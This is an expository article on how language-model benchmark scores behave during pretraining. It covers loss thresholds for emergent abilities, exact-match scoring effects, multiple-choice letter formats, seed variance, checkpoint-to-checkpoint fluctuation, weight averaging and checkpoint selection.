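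The selection experiment is fairly convincing evidence that the choice of text affects scores, though selecting for vocabulary also selects for topic and style, which may account for much of the effect. The measure failed to rank data sets correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. Kim and colleagues did not try it on closed-book trivia, where the model needs to have seen a particular fact and not just its words.

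UCE also can't explain why a score rises within one run, because if the data mix stays the same throughout, so does its match with the benchmark. It does help explain why one model's curve is higher than another's. Two models can predict their own training data equally well and still differ by several points on HellaSwag, because one was trained on text that resembles HellaSwag more closely. The single curve that Xia and colleagues found for OPT should therefore hold only among models trained on the same data.

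## Zhipu AI's models: scores that stay at chance until loss reaches a threshold

In the LLaMA and OPT runs, average scores rose as loss fell from early in training. Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University extended the comparison to harder tests in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They report that scores on MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese counterparts instead stayed at chance level until training loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose.

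They present this threshold as evidence that emergent abilities are real, against the well-known argument that the scoring method creates them. How strongly it supports that claim depends on what a model is learning when its MMLU score starts to rise. Studies of answer formats suggest that much of what it learns then is how to answer with a letter.

### Three large models and 28 small ones

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, the two smaller ones on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, which gave roughly 200 checkpoints across the three models. All three used the same tokenizer and training text, which was four parts English to one part Chinese.

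The twelve tests form six pairs, each with one English and one Chinese test of the same kind. The table shows how closely scores followed training loss across the checkpoints. Spearman's coefficient is −1 if every fall in loss comes with a rise in score, and Pearson's is −1 if the points lie on a downward-sloping straight line.

| Kind of test | English test | Spearman | Pearson | Chinese test | Spearman | Pearson |
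|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | TriviaQA | −0.996 | −0.994 | NLPCC-KBQA | −0.984 | −0.982 |
| Commonsense | HellaSwag | −0.996 | −0.994 | ClozeT | −0.986 | −0.985 |
| Reading | RACE | −0.977 | −0.963 | C3 | −0.988 | −0.993 |
| Word reference | WinoGrande | −0.978 | −0.988 | CLUEWSC | −0.947 | −0.972 |
| Exams | MMLU | −0.804 | −0.903 | C-Eval | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| School mathematics | GSM8K | −0.975 | −0.874 | GSM8K-Chinese | −0.948 | −0.829 |

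On the first four pairs, scores improved from the start, and the points from all three models lay on one curve when plotted against loss. When Du and colleagues plotted the same scores against compute, the models followed separate curves on most tests. WinoGrande scores followed loss about as closely as RACE scores did, which is another reason to give little weight to the tie between LLaMA's two largest models on WinoGrande.

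Du and colleagues describe scores on the exam and mathematics tests as flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. A flat stretch weakens the correlation because the scores vary randomly around 25%, so the order of the checkpoints is random too. GSM8K doesn't quite fit this description. Its Spearman coefficient is close to RACE's and much stronger than MMLU's, even though the GSM8K and MMLU coefficients come from the same checkpoints. GSM8K scores probably rose by fractions of a point while the loss was still above 2.2, too little to notice on a plot.

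Mid-run checkpoints are saved before the learning rate, which scales the weight updates, has finished decaying. Du and colleagues therefore also trained 28 smaller models, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. These had 300 million to 6 billion weights and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their final scores largely fell on the same curves as the checkpoint scores. On the four harder tests, all 28 models stayed close to chance. By the 6 × N × D rule, none used more than 9 × 10^21 FLOPs, while the three large models used between 2.7 × 10^22 and 4.8 × 10^23.

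Results from other developers' models support the single curve but can't confirm the threshold. LLaMA's models shared one trend, except at some points in the first tenth of the 65B model's training. Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints, also gave one curve for all sizes. But Meta published no MMLU or GSM8K scores for LLaMA partway through training, and the largest Pythia model never rises above chance on either test. The loss threshold of 2.2 therefore rests on three models trained on the same data.

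Du and colleagues go on to redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss. If η is the threshold, then

score above chance = 0 if L ≥ η, and f(L) if L < η

where f(L) grows as the loss L falls further. This would also explain sudden jumps between model sizes. Suppose that a developer trains four models on the same amount of text, that a model of unlimited size would reach a loss of 1.9, and that ten times as many weights halve the remaining gap. Models of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 billion weights might then have losses of 3.1, 2.5, 2.2 and 2.05. The loss falls smoothly, but with η at 2.2 the first three models score at chance and only the largest scores above it.

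### Jumps created by the scoring

The older definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper concluded that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. A larger model might therefore acquire a dangerous capability without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p and errors are independent, its chance of exactly matching a k-token answer is p^k. The table shows the result for a five-token answer.

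| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 4.5 |

The first column rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but the exact-match score rises by a quarter of a point at the first step and 42 points at the last. The jump looks even sharper on a small test. With p at 0.3, a model that answers 100 questions will most likely get none right, even though its true success rate is above zero.

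Errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the approximation worked well enough on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer, scores improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. Even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, which marks the whole answer right or wrong, once they added more questions.

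They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported for BIG-Bench appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two measures. The GPT-3 result is better evidence because the models' answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed.

This argument fits GSM8K well, because a solution has several steps and one wrong step usually spoils the final answer. p^k would then rise slowly near zero, as the GSM8K correlation suggests. The argument fits MMLU less well. Each answer is a single letter, and averaging over 14,042 questions should smooth out much of the effect of marking each one right or wrong, so a long flat line at 25% needs another explanation.

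### What a falling Brier score means

To test the argument, Du and colleagues rescored their checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first, the probability of the correct option, also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The second was the Brier score, which adds up, over a question's options, the squared differences between the model's probability and the true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). This score improved, meaning it fell, while the loss was still above the threshold.

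Du and colleagues reply that this improvement need not involve any knowledge. The table shows invented models answering four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The first two models are Du and colleagues' examples.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean probability of the correct option | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A a probability of 1 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
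| Always gives each option 0.25 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always gives A 0.70 and the others 0.10 each | 25% | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| As above, but moves 0.10 from A to the correct option when A is wrong | 25% | 0.325 | 0.795 |

The first three models don't use the question, yet their Brier scores range from 1.50 to 0.75. A Brier score that falls towards 0.75 may therefore mean only that the model has stopped favouring one letter, but a model has to use the question to score below 0.75.

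The fourth model shows that the converse does not hold. It has some knowledge, but its accuracy is still at chance and its Brier score is above 0.75. The mean probability of the correct option does reveal that knowledge, because this measure is exactly 0.25 for any model whose answer probabilities don't depend on the question, however strongly they favor one letter. The strongest part of the reply is that this measure stays flat while loss is above the threshold.

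Du and colleagues also reinterpret a result from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who showed that Google's LaMDA models improve smoothly under the Brier score on four BIG-Bench tasks where their accuracy jumps. Du and colleagues suspect that these Brier scores are divided by the number of options. If so, random guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25, and only the largest LaMDA model does better than that.

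The reply covers only half of the tests with a threshold, because Du and colleagues did not apply a continuous measure to GSM8K or its Chinese translation, where the argument about all-or-nothing scoring is strongest.

### Learning to answer with a letter

Both continuous measures still depend on the separate skill of answering with a letter. A model without that skill stays at chance level or worse on both, however much it knows. Du and colleagues appear to have scored MMLU by letter, since they discuss models that always favour one of A, B, C and D.

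Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, separated the two skills in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model family. They scored MMLU by letter and by the text of the answer:

| Chinchilla model | By letter | By text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model had learned some of the answers but could not give their letters. Lieberum and colleagues also made a multiple-choice test that needs no knowledge. The model only has to pick the option containing a token named in the prompt, yet only the 70B model did better than chance. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the skill appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, rather than because it is hard to learn.

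Training curves, such as those for OLMo-7B-0424, show the same gap between the letter score and the cloze (full-text) score. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports results for ten 7B models, each trained on 210 billion tokens and differing only in their initial weights. The models averaged 25.9% on MMLU when scored by letter and 37.5% when scored by cloze. Their mean probability for the correct letter was 0.251, about chance, so they reproduce Zhipu's flat line even under a continuous measure. Their cloze scores show that they had nevertheless learned some of the material.

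Madaan and colleagues then trained a 13B model for longer on the same data. Its letter score jumped at about 800 billion tokens, whether measured by accuracy or probability, and stayed above its cloze score from then on. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports a later rise in a 1.7B model, whose letter scores first rose above chance after 6 trillion tokens, by which time its cloze score seemed to have levelled off. The table also gives the compute each model had used, estimated with the 6 × N × D rule.

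| Model | Tokens when the MMLU letter score leaves chance | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B-0424 | About 400 billion | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOPs |
| Madaan and colleagues' 13B model | About 800 billion | 6.2 × 10^22 FLOPs |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | About 6 trillion | 6.1 × 10^22 FLOPs |

The token counts differ by a factor of 15, but compute differs by less than a factor of 4. A loss threshold would produce roughly this pattern, because a smaller model needs more text to reach the same loss. Du and colleagues may well have found a real threshold on MMLU, but for using the answer format rather than knowing the subjects. Small models can pass it with enough training. According to *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a 1.5B model, difficulty answering with letters is negligible or absent in models of 1 to 2 billion weights trained on more than 10 trillion tokens.

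The cloze format presents each option separately, so a model cannot handle an option such as "none of the above". Strong models therefore do much better by letter. Madaan and colleagues measured 78.7% by letter and 60.6% by cloze on MMLU for Meta's Llama 3 70B. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* gives MMLU scores by letter only, because all the models it compares do much better in that format. A cloze curve is more useful early in training and a letter curve later, but neither measures only knowledge.

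The most direct evidence comes from asking the same questions in different formats. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. On MMLU, scores rose sharply from chance when models answered by letter, even under the Brier score, but rose more smoothly in the cloze format. When they rewrote HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge as letter questions, both tests also showed emergence. HellaSwag is one of the tests on which Zhipu's models improved from the start.

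Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned the older models on questions from other multiple-choice tests. Before fine-tuning, MMLU scores rose above chance at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs of pre-training compute, the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they rose above chance at 5.6 × 10^20, the scale of Pythia 410M. The practice questions came to only about 20 million tokens, far too few to teach MMLU's 57 subjects. The smaller Pythia model has a higher pre-training loss, so fine-tuning must also have raised the loss at which MMLU scores rise above chance.

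Answer letters can't explain all of Zhipu's results. Du and colleagues say their RACE prompts resemble their MMLU prompts, yet RACE scores rose from the start. They attribute the difference to MMLU being harder, which may be part of the reason, since a RACE passage contains the information needed to answer. GSM8K doesn't use answer letters, but its threshold was at about the same loss. All-or-nothing scoring is a more likely explanation there, although fine-tuning on worked mathematics problems also made GSM8K scores rise above chance at lower compute.

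### The same ability at different times

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested whether training runs that differ only in their seed learn addition at about the same point, as they should if loss alone determined when an ability appears. They trained small models from 200 seeds at each size and evaluated them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As size increased, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. A developer who trains one model per size could easily see a jump in scores even though only the probability of success has changed.

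Training hundreds of large models would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper substitute for MMLU. They took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times with different random weights. Some copies ended near 0% because they did not produce a valid answer letter, while others reached 25% or more. The copies also split into separate groups by their loss on the MMLU answers, but not by their overall training loss. All 80 copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or higher.

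This is good evidence that models with similar overall loss can differ in whether they have learned the answer format. It is weaker evidence about ordinary pre-training, because the copies started from a trained model and their training data contained far more exam questions than web text does.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied complete pre-training runs of Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. In one task, the model has to continue a sequence by repeating what followed the latest token when it appeared earlier. Models of the same size learned this at different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

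The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two neighbouring checkpoints, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the jump. Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier tokens it draws on. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the ability.

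Answering multiple-choice questions with a letter may depend on a similar change. In Chinchilla 70B, Lieberum and colleagues found attention heads that attend to the letter of the correct option and copy it to the output. But Baherwani and colleagues did not test multiple choice, and they measured each ability mainly with a single prompt in small models. The ten 7B runs by Madaan and colleagues ended before their letter scores rose above chance, so they don't show how much the timing varies at that size.

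These results support a middle position in the dispute, that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, reaches the same conclusion and counts the split between seeds among the jumps that remain.

### Why the threshold cannot be foreseen

Even if a loss threshold is real, it can't be located from the scores of models whose loss is still above it. The formula from Du and colleagues puts the score at chance for every loss above the threshold, η. Their 28 small models all scored about 25% on MMLU, which is consistent with a threshold of 2.2, 2.0 or 1.8, or with no threshold at all. These scores also contain no information about f, which relates score to loss below the threshold, so a forecaster could not have predicted whether the 32B model would finish at 30% or 70%.

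Another developer can't assume the figure of 2.2 applies to their model either, unless they use the same tokenizer and training data. Differences between random seeds may also make it harder to predict when a particular run will acquire the ability.

A model can also change a lot while its score stays flat. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used checkpoints of OLMo 2, Ai2's open model, and problems similar to GSM8K. It trained each checkpoint further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. A checkpoint from 34 billion tokens into pre-training gained 0.4 points on average, while one from 3.9 trillion tokens started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points. The later checkpoint's starting score gave almost no indication of how much it could learn.

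To forecast a score while loss is still above the threshold, a developer therefore needs a measure that is already changing, such as the cloze score or the response to a small amount of fine-tuning.

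## LLM-jp: scores that rise and fall between neighbouring checkpoints

Even after a score has risen above chance, it doesn't climb evenly. The LLM-jp project saved hundreds of checkpoints of each of its models. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, used these checkpoints to measure how much benchmark scores change over short stretches of training. Scores improved in the long run but kept rising and falling until the end of training. This is a practical problem because developers commonly keep the checkpoint with the highest score.

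### Seven models and nine kinds of task

The seven models have between 150 million and 13 billion weights, and LLM-jp trained each on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and source code. For most of each run, it saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Nishida and colleagues tested the checkpoints on nine categories of task, with four solved examples in each prompt. These include exams (MMLU and a Japanese version of it), commonsense questions, arithmetic word problems, reading comprehension, translation, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

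Scores fluctuated throughout training in every category except translation. The translation measure, COMET, rates each translation on a continuous scale, which probably helped limit the fluctuation. But such partial credit can't be the whole explanation, because the reading and question-answering tests also gave it, for overlapping characters, and their scores still fluctuated.

For the 13B model, Nishida and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of each score over the last fifth of the checkpoints, which cover roughly 440 billion tokens. Reading comprehension averaged 82.0% with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and question answering averaged 57.9% with a standard deviation of 1.2. Across the eight categories that fluctuated, the standard deviation ranged from 0.5 to 2.9 points and was at least 1.7 in six of them. If the standard deviation is 2 points, two random checkpoints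 will differ by more than 2.8 points about a third of the time.

The overall score was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A plain average of nine categories would vary by about that much if the categories fluctuated independently and translation hardly moved. A checkpoint with a low reading score therefore does not usually have low scores in every category.

The scores fluctuate because the model's answers to individual questions change. Nishida and colleagues plotted the model's marks on ten randomly chosen questions from each of three tests. The 13B model settled on an answer to some, but on many it kept switching between right and wrong answers long after early training.

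### Measuring the instability

Their first measure is the mean total variation (MTV), the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next:

MTV = (|L₂ − L₁| + |L₃ − L₂| + … + |Lₘ − Lₘ₋₁|) / (m − 1)

Here L₁ to Lₘ are the scores at m successive checkpoints. If the scores are 50, 54, 49, 53 and 50, they change by 4, 5, 4 and 3 points, so the MTV is 4.0. Averaging each neighbouring pair of scores gives 52, 51.5, 51 and 51.5, and the MTV falls to 0.5.

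The MTV counts progress as well as fluctuation. Scores of 50, 54, 58, 62 and 66 also have an MTV of 4.0, although they never fall. Nishida and colleagues reduce this problem by using only the last fifth of the checkpoints, when progress is slow. They also calculate the MTV for each question and then average the results. For a question marked right or wrong, the MTV is the share of checkpoints at which the mark changes.

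A model can also change its answer without changing its mark, for example from "Osaka" to "Kyoto" when the right answer is "Nara". The second measure, the instability score, catches this by comparing the model's outputs with each other:

IS = average of (1 − similarity between the outputs of neighbouring checkpoints)

With exact matching, similarity is 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ. The switch from Osaka to Kyoto therefore adds nothing to the MTV but counts fully towards the instability score.

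Neither measure fell consistently as models got larger. By contrast, Nishida and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues as finding smoother progress in larger models. However, the three largest LLM-jp models used batches twice as big, so their neighbouring checkpoints are about 4.2 billion tokens apart, compared with 2.1 billion for the smaller ones. Answers can change more when there is more training between checkpoints, which could hide a modest benefit of size.

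### Which error bar to use

A measured score can be inaccurate because the test has a limited number of questions, because the weights keep changing during training, or because a model that samples its answers at random may answer the same question differently each time. Only the last two can make scores rise and fall between neighbouring checkpoints, since every checkpoint answers the same questions.

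The standard error of a single score is therefore the wrong measure for comparing two checkpoints. Suppose that late in training a model always gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, always gets 300 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 200 right. Its average score is 60%, with a standard error of 1.55 points. A developer who treated two checkpoints as independent would ignore any difference below 4.3 points. But 800 of the questions can't contribute to a difference, so the standard deviation of the difference is only 1.0 point, and a gap of 2 points is unusual.

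The amount a score fluctuates between checkpoints is the wrong measure for judging a claim about general ability. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) points out that even a perfectly smooth training curve could mislead, because another equally good set of questions might rank the models differently. The remedy is to compare two models question by question, and then average out the fluctuations between checkpoints.

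Wang shows the effect of each step by comparing two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 programming tasks. One run scored higher throughout. When Wang ignored that both runs were tested on the same tasks, the difference could not be distinguished from noise. A paired comparison put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

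Asking each question several times reduces sampling noise. In an example by Miller, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

Always taking the most probable answer may need less compute, but a tiny change in the weights can then turn a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse. Miller advises against making a model's answers less random just to reduce noise.

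### Averaging weights and taking votes

Nishida and colleagues tried two ways of steadying the scores without changing the training. In checkpoint averaging, they averaged each weight over the 2 to 20 most recent checkpoints and tested the resulting model. In a checkpoint ensemble, they ran the recent checkpoints separately and took the most common answer. The ensemble needs a short list of possible answers, so they used it only for the exams, the commonsense questions and the sentence-inference tests.

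They also give an argument that averaging can't increase the variation. It assumes that the averaged model scores about the same as the average of the checkpoints that went into it. With a window of n checkpoints, moving on by one checkpoint adds the newest score and drops the oldest, so the averaged score changes by

(newest score − dropped score) / n

This equals the average of the n single changes in between. Rises and falls among them partly cancel, and their average can't be larger than the average of their sizes, so the MTV can't go up, apart from small effects at the two ends of the sequence. In the example above, the first two pair averages differ by only (49 − 50)/2, or half a point, because the rise to 54 and the fall to 49 almost cancel.

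The assumption is a first-order approximation in which the score changes in proportion to small movements of the weights, so weights halfway between two checkpoints have a score halfway between theirs. Nishida and colleagues consider this reasonable late in training, when neighbouring checkpoints are close together, but their results suggest that it is only roughly true. In most categories, averaged models had scores that were both steadier and higher on average. The approximation predicts no gain, and where scores are still rising it predicts a slight loss, because the average includes older checkpoints.

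The argument also applies less well to voting than they suggest. If three of five checkpoints answer a question correctly, their average score is 0.6, but their vote scores 1. If a model alternates between right and wrong at every checkpoint, the result of a vote among the last three checkpoints would alternate too.

On the three categories where Nishida and colleagues compared the two methods, both steadily reduced the MTV and the instability score as the window grew. Voting stabilised results on individual questions more than averaging did, but averaging raised scores more. Averaging also takes much less compute to use, because the developer runs one model instead of up to twenty.

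### MaP: merged weights and repeated answers

Nishida and colleagues did not address the noise from sampling answers. In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) addressed both this noise and the fluctuation of the weights during training, using models of 1 to 8 billion parameters they had trained. They averaged the weights of recent checkpoints, then scored mathematics and programming by Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, its Pass@16 on that problem is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

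They measured steadiness with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of checkpoints and counts how often the later one scores higher. τ is 1 if the score rises at every checkpoint and near 0 if the order looks random. In the sequence 50, 54, 49, 53, 50, the later score is higher in 4 of the 10 pairs, so τ is −0.2 by their formula.

The table shows τ for their 8B model. MATH is a second mathematics test, and HumanEval and MBPP ask for short programs.

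| Benchmark | One checkpoint, one answer | Five checkpoints merged | Pass@16 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.863 | 0.910 | 0.871 | 0.926 |
| MATH | 0.788 | 0.874 | 0.850 | 0.895 |
| HumanEval | 0.378 | 0.310 | 0.374 | 0.631 |
| MBPP | 0.579 | 0.839 | 0.794 | 0.778 |
| Average | 0.652 | 0.733 | 0.722 | 0.808 |

The combination also raised the average τ from 0.64 to 0.80 in the 1B model and from 0.64 to 0.78 in the 4B model. The gains varied by benchmark. On HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, neither method alone helped the 8B model, while on MBPP merging alone did better than the combination.

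In a separate comparison on 14 benchmarks, merging four checkpoints raised τ on all except MMLU. The largest gain was on the reading test RACE, from 0.237 to 0.745. Merging more checkpoints did not always raise τ further, and with twelve, τ on RACE fell to 0.479.

Pass@k is unsuitable for multiple choice. A model that guesses at random four times on a four-option question will get the right answer at least once 68% of the time, so the score mostly reflects guessing. On the Chinese exam collection CMMLU, τ fell from 0.910 with single answers to 0.304 with Pass@4.

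Any moving average makes a curve smoother, even one of pure noise, so a higher τ is weaker evidence than it looks. A better test is whether the steadier score predicts something outside the curve. Wang and colleagues trained 12 small models in different ways, fine-tuned them all the same way, and compared their rankings before and after. When the models were scored on single answers, half of the 66 pairs swapped places, so the earlier ranking predicted the later one no better than chance. With Pass@16, only 15 pairs swapped. This supports Pass@k as a measure of what a half-trained model can learn to do, although the experiment used one set of small models and didn't test merging.

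The MaP analysis also suggests that averaged models score higher because averaging weights roughly imitates the learning-rate decay at the end of a run. An averaged model therefore partly resembles the finished model, and its score isn't directly comparable with an ordinary checkpoint's.

### Tokens that models learn and then forget

Some falls in a curve are not random, and averaging over neighbouring checkpoints shouldn't remove them. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained the same small model five times, each time with different initial weights and a different data order. The model had 124 million weights and saw about 33 billion tokens. They tracked its predictions of one million tokens of unseen text across 222 checkpoints per run.

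They separated two kinds of instability. Short-term variability is the standard deviation of a token's loss over the last quarter of training. Forgettability is the sum of all the rises in a smoothed version of the token's loss curve, so it captures longer periods in which a prediction gets worse. One highly forgettable token is "lane", which the model has to predict after "handles tedious tasks so fast" in an advertisement for a program called fastlane.

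The smoothed curves for the same token were very similar across runs, often with peaks and dips in the same places. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. Since each run used the text in a different order, Chang and colleagues conclude that much of the forgetting comes from changes that the model regularly goes through at a certain stage, rather than from the text it was just trained on.

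Many of these declines are temporary. Chang and colleagues picked out 269 tokens that were among the most forgettable but that the model eventually predicted very well. For 92% of them, the loss had suddenly risen by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. A rise of that size cuts a token's probability to less than a fifth of its previous value.

Rare tokens were less stable than common ones, both in the short term and between runs. Forgetting depended more on how likely the token was to follow the four before it. Together, all the text features that Chang and colleagues tried explained only 27% of the differences in forgettability.

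These losses show that a smooth average can hide large changes on individual tokens. A rise in the loss on one token needn't mean that the model has got worse, because it may be learning a rule that improves its predictions elsewhere. The losses come from single tokens in a very small model, so they don't show how often benchmark scores dip for the same reason. A dip in a benchmark curve that lasts for many checkpoints and appears again in a second run is more likely to be a stage of learning than noise.

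### Picking a lucky checkpoint

The highest score in a fluctuating series tends to overstate the model's ability. If twenty equally good checkpoints had scores that varied independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, similar to the spread in several LLM-jp categories, the highest score would be 3.7 points above the true level on average. Neighbouring checkpoints are not fully independent, so the real figure would be somewhat lower, but it would grow as a developer compared more checkpoints.

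The same problem arises when a developer compares two training methods at a single checkpoint. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested whether a short warm-up on sequences of matching brackets helps a model learn language. They compared models with and without the warm-up in 12 settings, covering three model sizes and four data mixes. One test was BLiMP, in which the model must give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one.

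For each setting, they calculated the effect of the warm-up at the last checkpoint and as an average over six checkpoints from the second half of training. On BLiMP, the two estimates had opposite signs in 6 of the 12 settings. In one of them, the warm-up seemed to add 2.9 points at the last checkpoint, but the six-checkpoint average showed a loss of 0.3 points. For the mean score on ten other benchmarks, which cover reading, science and commonsense, the two estimates had the same sign in every setting.

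Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that most of their BLiMP differences are smaller than the variation within a run, and so can't show whether the warm-up teaches grammar. A single checkpoint can also be misleading. In a longer run with a 3B model, the difference on BLiMP was +3.1 points after 42 billion tokens and −15.5 points after 100 billion, while the difference on the ten other benchmarks stayed between +0.7 and +1.6.

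BLiMP has 67,000 sentence pairs, so its total score would hardly move if the model's answers changed independently. The answers must be changing in groups, probably because many pairs test the same rule with similar words, so a small change in the model affects them all at once. The variation was concentrated in the parts of BLiMP that test meaning, such as the use of quantifiers, where the standard deviation between checkpoints averaged 5.7 points, compared with 0.9 in the parts that test syntax. Adding questions of the same kind would therefore do little to steady the curve, while averaging over checkpoints or over different kinds of test would do more.

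Evidence from fine-tuning suggests that searching for the best checkpoint may not be worth the effort. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared ways of choosing a checkpoint from models trained on mathematics problems. Larger validation sets led to better choices, but the study could not establish that the chosen checkpoints were better than the last one. Gains also looked larger when the same questions were used both to choose the checkpoint and to score it.

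A developer who wants to choose a checkpoint should therefore use one set of questions for the choice and another for the reported score. For comparing training methods, an average over the last several checkpoints is safer than any single one. The variation between neighbouring checkpoints can also indicate how much scores vary between runs that differ in their seed or data order, which takes far more compute to measure. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found a correlation of 0.9 or above between the two.

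## Ai2's 30 benchmarks: which curves can tell two models apart

A benchmark score that fluctuates by a point between checkpoints can still separate two models that differ by ten points, but not two that differ by half a point. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues at Ai2 calculate the ratio of the difference between models (signal) to the fluctuation between checkpoints (noise) for 30 benchmarks. They use 900,000 benchmark results from models with 60 million to 32 billion weights. The abstract gives the number of models as 375 and the main text gives it as 465. The larger figure includes 120 late checkpoints from only four training runs.

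Ai2's researchers wanted to know which benchmarks developers can rely on when they use small models to make decisions, such as which of two collections of training text to use. Much of the background comes from two earlier projects. A Meta project measured how much scores vary between seeds, and Ai2's DataDecide compared 25 collections of training text at many model sizes.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

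Madaan and colleagues tested more than 280 models and checkpoints on 13 benchmarks. These included 21 checkpoints from each of their ten 7B models, which differed only in their initial weights. The table shows the standard deviation of scores across the ten models, averaged over the checkpoints. Monotonicity is Kendall's τ between the scores and the order of the checkpoints. COPA is a commonsense test with only 100 questions.

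| Benchmark | Kind | Mean final score | Standard deviation between seeds | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Commonsense | 70.1% | 0.21 points | 0.99 |
| PIQA | Commonsense | 76.9% | 0.41 points | 0.87 |
| SIQA | Commonsense | 46.7% | 0.55 points | 0.66 |
| COPA | Commonsense | 78.8% | 2.15 points | 0.56 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 42.7% | 0.45 points | 0.99 |
| NaturalQuestions | Trivia | 16.4% | 0.60 points | 0.91 |
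| MMLU, cloze | Exams | 37.5% | 0.22 points | 0.95 |
| MMLU, by letter | Exams | 25.9% | 0.57 points | 0.09 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 4.1% | 0.41 points | 0.74 |

If these figures hold for another recipe, a gap between two runs of 0.6 points on HellaSwag, about 1.5 on SIQA or about 6 on COPA probably reflects more than a difference in seed. SIQA also has one of the least steady curves, which fits Meta's doubts about it during the LLaMA runs. On MMLU, only the cloze scores rose steadily. The 13 benchmarks include no dedicated reading comprehension test, so the evidence on reading comes from Ai2.

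Run-to-run variation differs across other training recipes. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.55 points over five runs on six benchmarks, similar to Meta's. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between eight 1.3B models trained on 100 billion tokens, even with the data order fixed, although HellaSwag scores were relatively stable. A developer should probably treat Meta's figures as a lower limit on run-to-run variation for smaller models.

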